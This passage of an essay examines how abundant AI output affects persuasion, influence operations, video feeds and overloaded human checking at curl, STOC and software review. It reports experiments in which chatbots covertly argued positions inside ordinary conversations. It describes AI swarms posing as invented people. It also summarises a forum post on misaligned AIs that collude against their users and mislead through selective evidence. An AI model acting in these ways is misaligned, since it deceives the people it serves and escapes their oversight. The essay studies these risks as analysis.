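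The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the best of these methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. That is a large effect for one conversation, but far from the complete manipulation Hotz described.

### AI against champion debaters

Chatbots can already persuade people more effectively than expert humans can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people discussed a British policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement with the policy before and after. The effects below are given in points, relative to an ordinary chat about something else.

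| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders in these contests did better than the AI's average.

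The experiment supports Fridman's point about speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

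People can read only so much AI text. At 294 words a reply and 6.5 replies a conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. An AI that wrote ten times as much would lose most of its advantage unless people were willing to read for over an hour.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chat with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

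Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. However, participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most people don't spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger.

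### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company could avoid the need for willing debaters by having its chatbot slip arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search, voice and image tools to test this. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

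- **Covert:** the chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- **Open:** people used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.
- **Control:** people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.

All participants were paid for having at least ten conversations a week. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up easily in talk about jobs, money or AI.

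Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. The covert effect on that scale was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test.

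The subject rarely came up, which explains much of this result. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, and people averaged two or three such conversations, so they read roughly 100 to 160 words on it in eight weeks, fewer than the 212 in the single open chat.

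The effect was small only partly because the argument came up rarely. Adjusting for people who never received it doubles the effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they weren't more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills may be too weak to change people's minds.

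The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing more customers, and outsiders could detect this by sending the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers.

A determined company could persuade people more effectively than this experiment did. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade. Outsiders could also publish large numbers of slanted pages for chatbots to find and repeat, so that even pages nobody reads directly could reach people. But opinions on abortion or immigration are probably harder to change than opinions on basic income, and people seldom ask chatbots about elections. According to Anthropic, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late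 September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

### Crowds of invented people

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a hundred humanities of AI output could supply any number of apparent supporters. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of groups of cooperating AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go.

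Suppose 40 residents comment on a plan for a new road, 30 against it and 10 in favour. If an operator adds 40 invented residents in favour, the comments become 50 to 30 for the road. To be believable, each invented resident needs a posting history, a writing style and opinions about other things. That used to take a staff of people, but one person can now do it with 40 copies of a model. The operator can also try several arguments and keep only the ones real residents answer.

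The trick works because readers treat 40 comments from one source as 40 separate judgements. It needs far less output than Hotz had in mind, since most people see only the first few dozen replies.

Documented influence operations that used AI have mostly achieved little. In May 2024 OpenAI reported closing the accounts of five covert campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and articles. OpenAI found no sign that its tools had meaningfully enlarged the campaigns' audiences, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. These were early attempts with weaker models, and OpenAI could report only on campaigns it had caught.

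Two other cases suggest that reach is a bigger obstacle than quality. Morgan Wack and colleagues reported in 2025 that the operators of a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more after they began using AI. People in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The other case is an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users award a point to anyone who changes their mind. Without telling the forum, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments under invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. Their draft paper reported that the accounts won points three to six times as often as people did, but the researchers dropped plans to publish it after an outcry. Unlike most people on social media, the forum's users had come looking for arguments.

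None of these cases tested whether a false majority changes minds, because each measured reach or the strength of individual messages. Chatbot experiments can't show this either, because each participant talks to only one persuader.

### Endless video

Hotz's own example, which he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast, was the video in David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*. Anyone who watches it wants only to watch it again. Hotz thought the human brain was too complex for one fixed video to have this effect, so a model would have to keep generating new material. In his worst case, people stare at the feed and forget to eat, though he conceded it would be hard to get everybody this way.

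OpenAI was one of two companies that launched feeds of AI video in September 2025. Its app, Sora, let people put themselves into short clips. It topped the charts in Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Monthly downloads peaked at over three million in November, then fell to about 1.1 million by February, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures, reported by IBTimes UK.

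OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website. Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading developer was short of it, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes it as unprofitable. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 of its characters, but the deal fell through.

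Meta's feed, Vibes, began inside the company's AI app, and by early 2026 Meta was testing it as a separate app. Meta reported that people made three times as much content in its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* points out that Vibes didn't exist a year earlier, so growth was almost certain. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* reports that Meta gave no exact usage figures.

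None of these numbers measures viewing time. Downloads count people who try an app, and Meta's figure counts what people make. According to Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, Sora's biggest fans browsed the feed but were apparently more interested in making their own videos.

Sora's decline is evidence against the idea that abundance alone makes AI video irresistible. It is weaker evidence about the feed Hotz described, because Sora's videos began with a user typing in an idea, while his feed would generate each clip from the viewer's reaction to the last one. Such a feed would take a great deal of computing for every viewer, but a hundred humanities would remove the computing shortage that helped end Sora.

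A generated feed would also face strong competition from TikTok and Instagram, which already use every pause and swipe to choose from an enormous stock of videos that people made. Generated videos would increase viewing only if they offered a particular viewer something that no existing video did. Hotz said that recommendation algorithms predict what people will linger on, and that outrage does best. A generator with the same goal would presumably produce more outrage.

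### Who holds the compute

Hotz wanted everyone to have AI so that they could use it to filter out manipulation. He told Fridman that he started the tiny corp to keep computing power decentralised. He thought that if Nvidia's chips became ten times better than anyone else's, whoever secured them would have a great advantage, and a government might nationalise Nvidia.

Hotz wants AI spread widely because he thinks good people outnumber bad ones, so giving it to everybody gives it to more good people than bad. If only a small group has it, the outcome depends on who is in the group, and he thinks power usually goes to the wrong people. Fridman pointed out that a few people already control nuclear weapons. Hotz replied that a personal AI could protect its owner from other people's AIs, whereas one nuclear weapon is no defence against another. He respected the view that nobody should have powerful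 AI, but not the view that only trusted authorities should have it.

One manipulator can write to thousands of people, so comparing the numbers of good and bad people isn't quite enough. If one person in 1,000 used a machine to send 10,000 manipulative messages a day, everyone would receive ten a day. The defender would still have the advantage, because reading those messages takes little computation. Ten messages of 200 words come to about 2,700 tokens, and a model with 65 billion weights needs about 3.5×10^14 FLOP to read them. One of Hotz's tinyboxes could do that in about half a second at its rated speed.

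Judging the messages is harder than reading them. A filter could check factual claims, and the 2025 experiments suggest that this works reasonably well. In them, a model with web search rated the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But a message can contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving out others. A filter strict enough to block such messages would also block most honest advocacy.

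Hotz himself had raised a more basic objection eight months before the interview. In *a hope* (geohot, 2022), he wrote, "If AI is just compute, it's already over." He argued that compute scales well and so favours centralised powers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips had a combined rated speed equal to that of about 2.3 million tinyboxes. According to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, he called the control of AI by a few closed laboratories "neofeudalism" in a later essay.

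In the persuasion experiments, the laptop-sized Llama model matched GPT-4o after training, which makes the gap in compute look less decisive. Charities and local campaigns could afford a model as persuasive as a large company's, but so could a fraudster, who could also remove any safeguards its developer had built in.

Equal access to the best models wouldn't make everyone equally powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could still decide which positions the models will argue for. Open models reduce that power, because users can retrain them and run them privately. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate over releasing such models shallow. Hotz, for instance, sells computers for running models at home, while companies that keep their models closed sell access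 to them.

A personal AI may also act against its owner's interests. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an AI safety forum, considers models that have goals of their own and could cooperate with one another against the people relying on them. Having two of them debate wouldn't necessarily expose the deception, because a model can mislead by stressing some evidence and ignoring the rest. Hotz's filter has a similar weakness even if machines with their own aims are science fiction, as he says, because whoever trained or altered it could slant what its owner reads. An AI that screens everything its owner reads has more opportunity to do this than Velez's chatbot had.

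## What happens when material arrives faster than it can be checked

Most people can scroll past much of what reaches them, but software maintainers, conference committees and public officials have to look at everything they receive. Too much material therefore does them harm even if every item is honest.

Suppose that *a* items arrive each day and the checkers can finish *c*. If a backlog starts at *B* and *a* stays larger than *c*, then:

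backlog after t days = B + (a − c) × t

A team that can check 10 items a day and receives 13 will have a backlog of 90 after a month and nearly 1,100 after a year. Even perfect accuracy would not slow the backlog's growth unless the team also worked faster.

Delays become long even before arrivals exceed capacity. If items arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, standard queueing theory puts the average time from arrival to completion at 1 ÷ (c − a) days, where c is the number of items that can be checked per day and a is the number that arrive. For a team that can check 10 a day, the average is about five hours when 5 arrive, one day when 9 arrive and ten days when 9.9 arrive. A small increase in arrivals can therefore cause long delays for a team that has kept up for years.

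### Seconds to write, hours to check

A 500-word page is about 670 tokens. Writing it costs two thirds of a cent at $10 per million tokens, the price implied by the cost of GPT-5's work on METR's programming tasks. The chatbot that beat champion debaters produced 294 words in under a second, and at that rate a page takes less than two seconds.

A person reading 238 words a minute takes about two minutes to read the page. At $50 an hour, that costs $1.75, or 260 times as much as writing it. If the page makes ten factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, reading and checking it costs over $43. If one copy of a model wrote a page every two seconds for eight hours, reading its output would take 63 people eight hours, and checking the claims as well would take more than 1,500.

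AI text may also take longer to read than human text. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow reading, such as three or more nouns in a row, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and long gaps between words that belong together. All nine leading models in the study used more rare word sequences than human writers did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one.

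To check that this came from the style and not the subject, the researchers used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. The meaning stayed roughly the same, but most of the difficult features became rarer, so the models could have written the same thing more simply.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on maths and code is responsible, because it rewards right answers whether or not anyone can follow the text. To test this, they trained a small model to turn data into sentences and penalised it for length. It learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent wordings almost every time, for instance by leaving out an optional "that", whereas people vary their choice with the context. The model also chose shorter wordings in similar constructions it hadn't been trained on, but mostly not in unrelated ones.

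The study didn't time any readers, so it doesn't show how much slower AI text is to read. Developers also seem able to fix the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

In an extreme case, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

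Some of the proofs came with versions that Lean, a proof-checking program, had verified. As Gasarch points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Confirming this takes far less work than checking every step, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. AI can help with that too. Gasarch's co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

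### Bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations. In September 2025 its security team of seven was receiving three or four reports of possible vulnerabilities a week, and each took from a few hours to several days to assess, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had long paid rewards for real flaws. AI made it easy to try for the money without finding any. One report described a crash that had never happened in a function that didn't exist.

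Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, that worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting they had used it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. In January 2026 seven reports came in within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and Stenberg ended the rewards.

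The nonsense vulnerability reports mostly stopped, but reports kept arriving in high volume. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by autumn they were "typically accurate and correct", so he couldn't in good conscience ignore them. Accurate reports also take longer to check, because someone has to work out whether an attacker could use the bug, whereas a maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he described AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security. Several people running the same tools also report the same bug.

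Stenberg cleared the whole inbox in mid-September, and within days there were half a dozen new reports to assess (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 13 September 2026). In October, about ten arrived each day for several days (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). If a report takes four hours of work in total, the old rate of three or four a week took each member of curl's team two hours a week. Ten a day would take each of them 40 hours a week, on top of everything else they have to do.

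In response, the team has required people since 26 October to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of past submissions fell below the "high" category, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). But attackers can also read about publicly posted flaws before they are fixed. The team also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, which slows careful contributors as much as careless ones.

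Ten days later, a single automated email from Anthropic listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. That is about 13 weeks' worth of reports at the 2025 rate. curl had signed up for the scan, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thought somebody else would otherwise have found the same flaws. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and suggested fixes for many of them, which saves some work.

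A refundable deposit could have dealt with the earlier, invented reports. If *p* is the chance that a report is valid, its sender can expect to gain:

p × reward − (1 − p) × deposit − cost of writing it

Suppose the reward is $500, an AI report costs $1 and one in a hundred is valid. The sender makes an average of $4 a report without a deposit, but loses $5.90 if each invalid report forfeits a $10 deposit. A skilled researcher who is right half the time would forfeit an average of $5 a report and earn $250. But some honest people can't easily send money abroad, or don't trust strangers to judge their report fairly. A deposit also does nothing about accurate reports, which are now curl's main problem.

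### 1,665 papers for STOC 2027

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had "~800 submissions" for 2025 and 2026, according to one of its policy documents. This must mean about 800 each year, because the same document forecasts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, based on submission growth of 50% and 66% at similar conferences. The day after the 2027 deadline, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers.

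If each paper gets three reviews:

1,665 × 3 = 4,995 reviews

4,995 ÷ 99 committee members ≈ 50 each

With 800 papers, each member of a committee the same size would have had 24. Members can pass papers to outside reviewers, but those reviewers come from the same small field. Decisions are announced 13 weeks after the deadline, so anyone doing 50 reviews would have to finish nearly four a week on top of a normal job. If a careful review takes a full day, all the reviews together would take about 20 working years.

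The committee was worried about more than numbers. AI can now make progress on important open problems for people who don't understand the problem or know why it matters, and STOC's organisers didn't want speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers. The committee voted for several changes, which it calls experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
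- Authors must give their names, and the organisers post every paper publicly.
- One of the authors must record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but have to disclose it, apart from light editing of an author's own text.

The limit of five papers per author can't control the total by itself, since 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers. It mainly stops a few people from submitting dozens each. Fortnow says in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the limit may hurt students whose supervisor works on many papers at once.

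Public posting makes authors put their reputation behind a paper. It also lets reviewers use AI without leaking confidential work. But authors could previously submit early results and extend them before publication. Fortnow expects some will now hold papers back or use AI to finish the extensions.

The video does the most to restore the old balance, because it makes submitting a paper take human time again. If each video takes a day to prepare and record, 1,665 papers will require more than six working years in total. Someone who generated a paper with a few prompts has to learn it well enough to explain it. STOC requires an author to appear on screen and treats any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn, so the final total may be lower than 1,665.

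Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching 50 would take each committee member about 21 hours. But they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Fortnow worries that this will count against non-native English speakers. Under STOC's call for papers, authors can ask for an exception to any of the rules, but they have to justify it.

The disclosure rule is harder to defend. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026), Gasarch asks what a reviewer should do with the information, since it shouldn't affect the decision and reviewers ought to look for errors anyway. The best answer may be that the disclosures will help future committees set their rules. Nobody submitting to STOC gains by lying about AI use, unlike the people who were after curl's rewards.

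ICLR, the AI conference, has a far bigger version of the problem. According to STOC's document, its submissions number 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR's new policy allows each author 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference. A track record is easy to check and difficult to fake in bulk. Among honest authors, the rule hurts newcomers with two good papers, who can submit only one of them.

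IJCAI, another AI conference, instead charged $100 in 2026 for each paper that shared an author with another submission. Papers whose authors submitted nothing else were exempt, but $100 matters much more to a student in a poor country than to a large laboratory.

### Handing the checking to machines

Unlike a committee that can turn papers away, a company wants all the code its programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

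By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the code changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
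| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes more than tripled, and people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many changes went without human review. Much of the extra reviewing was shallow. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

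He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may do worse.

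Programmers disagree about whether people should review code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person has to remain responsible for what goes into the codebase.

How safe it is to rely on AI reviewers depends on what they miss and how often they raise false alarms. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 83 published scientific papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91. A person would have to check about 16 reported problems to find one known error, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.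 Models are much better now, so these numbers are a poor guide to today's reviewers. Having several models review the same paper helps less than one would expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

An AI reviewer burdens honest authors least when they see its comments first. Before the 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional review by a tool based on Google's Gemini and didn't show the results to the committee. An author who finds a gap this way can fix it before submitting, which saves the human reviewers some work. A false alarm takes the author an hour or so to check and can't get the paper rejected.

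### Checks that need a laboratory

Checking is harder to automate when it involves cells or patients. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where software can test a candidate solution almost for free as soon as it appears. A biological experiment is slow and expensive, and often answers only part of the question.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data.

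Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three quarters, so most of them still save a lot of time. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they reported their habits from memory.

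A laboratory with 500 hypotheses can choose the best ten to test, and unlike bug reports, the untested ones do no harm while they wait. But a longer list helps only if the laboratory can rank the hypotheses well without testing them. Otherwise, the extra 490 just take time to sort.

### Too fast for anyone to step in

A single false item can do damage if it spreads faster than it can be corrected. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. One of the accounts that posted it had a paid verification badge and a name suggesting a link to Bloomberg News. The Dow Jones share index fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10. It had recovered by 10:13, but anyone who had sold at the bottom had already lost money. The local fire department denied there had been an explosion at 10:27.

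Small differences in the delay before a correction matter a great deal while an item is still spreading. If the item's audience doubles every five minutes, it will be four times its original size after 10 minutes and 16 times after 20. The correction then has to reach the same people. In a 2018 study of about 126,000 stories on Twitter, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

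Labels could help here because software can read them as soon as a picture appears. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of the camera or program that made a file and any later edits. A screenshot removes the record, and most genuine pictures don't have one, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake. If these records become common, people with older cameras will start to look suspicious.

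Google's watermark, SynthID, is embedded in the content itself. In text, it shifts the model's word choices in a pattern that a detector can find. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that users rated nearly 20 million Gemini answers about equally with and without it. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the pattern, and the detector can't identify text from models that don't use the watermark.

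Since September 2025, China has required AI content to carry both visible labels and labels hidden in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and mark content that seems to be AI-made. The EU's AI Act set similar duties to start in August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add hidden marks. The Act exempts AI text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

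Even a correct label can make readers trust a true statement less. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people trusted headlines less when they were labeled "AI-generated", including true headlines and ones that people had written. An honest writer who uses AI to fix their English would therefore lose readers' trust by admitting it. Labels also wouldn't have helped curl's maintainers, who needed to know whether a report was right, not who or what had written it.

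Automated systems can react to one another faster still. On 6 May 2010 a trading program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. It set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to the US regulators' report, high-speed trading programs then passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, about the time it takes to read 55 words, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, although together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra trading made the selling program sell faster. Economists still argue about how much the selling program contributed to that day's crash, but nobody could have stepped in during those 14 seconds.

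An automatic safeguard stopped the fall in the futures by halting trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. The same kind of pause could work for a feed or a group of agents. A platform might hold back any post whose audience is doubling every few minutes until someone has looked at it. That would also delay a genuine warning about a fire, so the pause has to be short and somebody has to be on duty to end it.

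### Comments from people who don't exist

Submitting a comment to a public consultation is free, and no committee rejects comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used the early language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid health programme, and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done.

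Even without AI, a public consultation can receive more comments than anyone can check. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. One person spending a minute on each comment would need about 180 working years to get through all 22 million.

Proof of personhood is meant to address this problem. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed that people prove once, to a government or another issuer, that they are real and haven't registered before. They would then get a credential that lets them prove this to websites without revealing their name. World, a company Sam Altman co-founded, does something similar by scanning people's irises. A consultation could then accept one comment per credential, and people banned by curl would find it harder to return under new accounts.

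A credential proves that a person exists, but that person may not have written the comment. They could lend their credential to an AI agent or rent it out. Even so, an operator who had to rent 40 credentials at $20 each would pay $800 for a fake crowd that now costs almost nothing. STOC would gain little, because its authors are already real people using their own names. Requiring credentials burdens honest people who lack identity papers or don't want a company to scan their eyes. A person who loses the credential could lose access to every site that asks for it, at least until the issuer replaces it.
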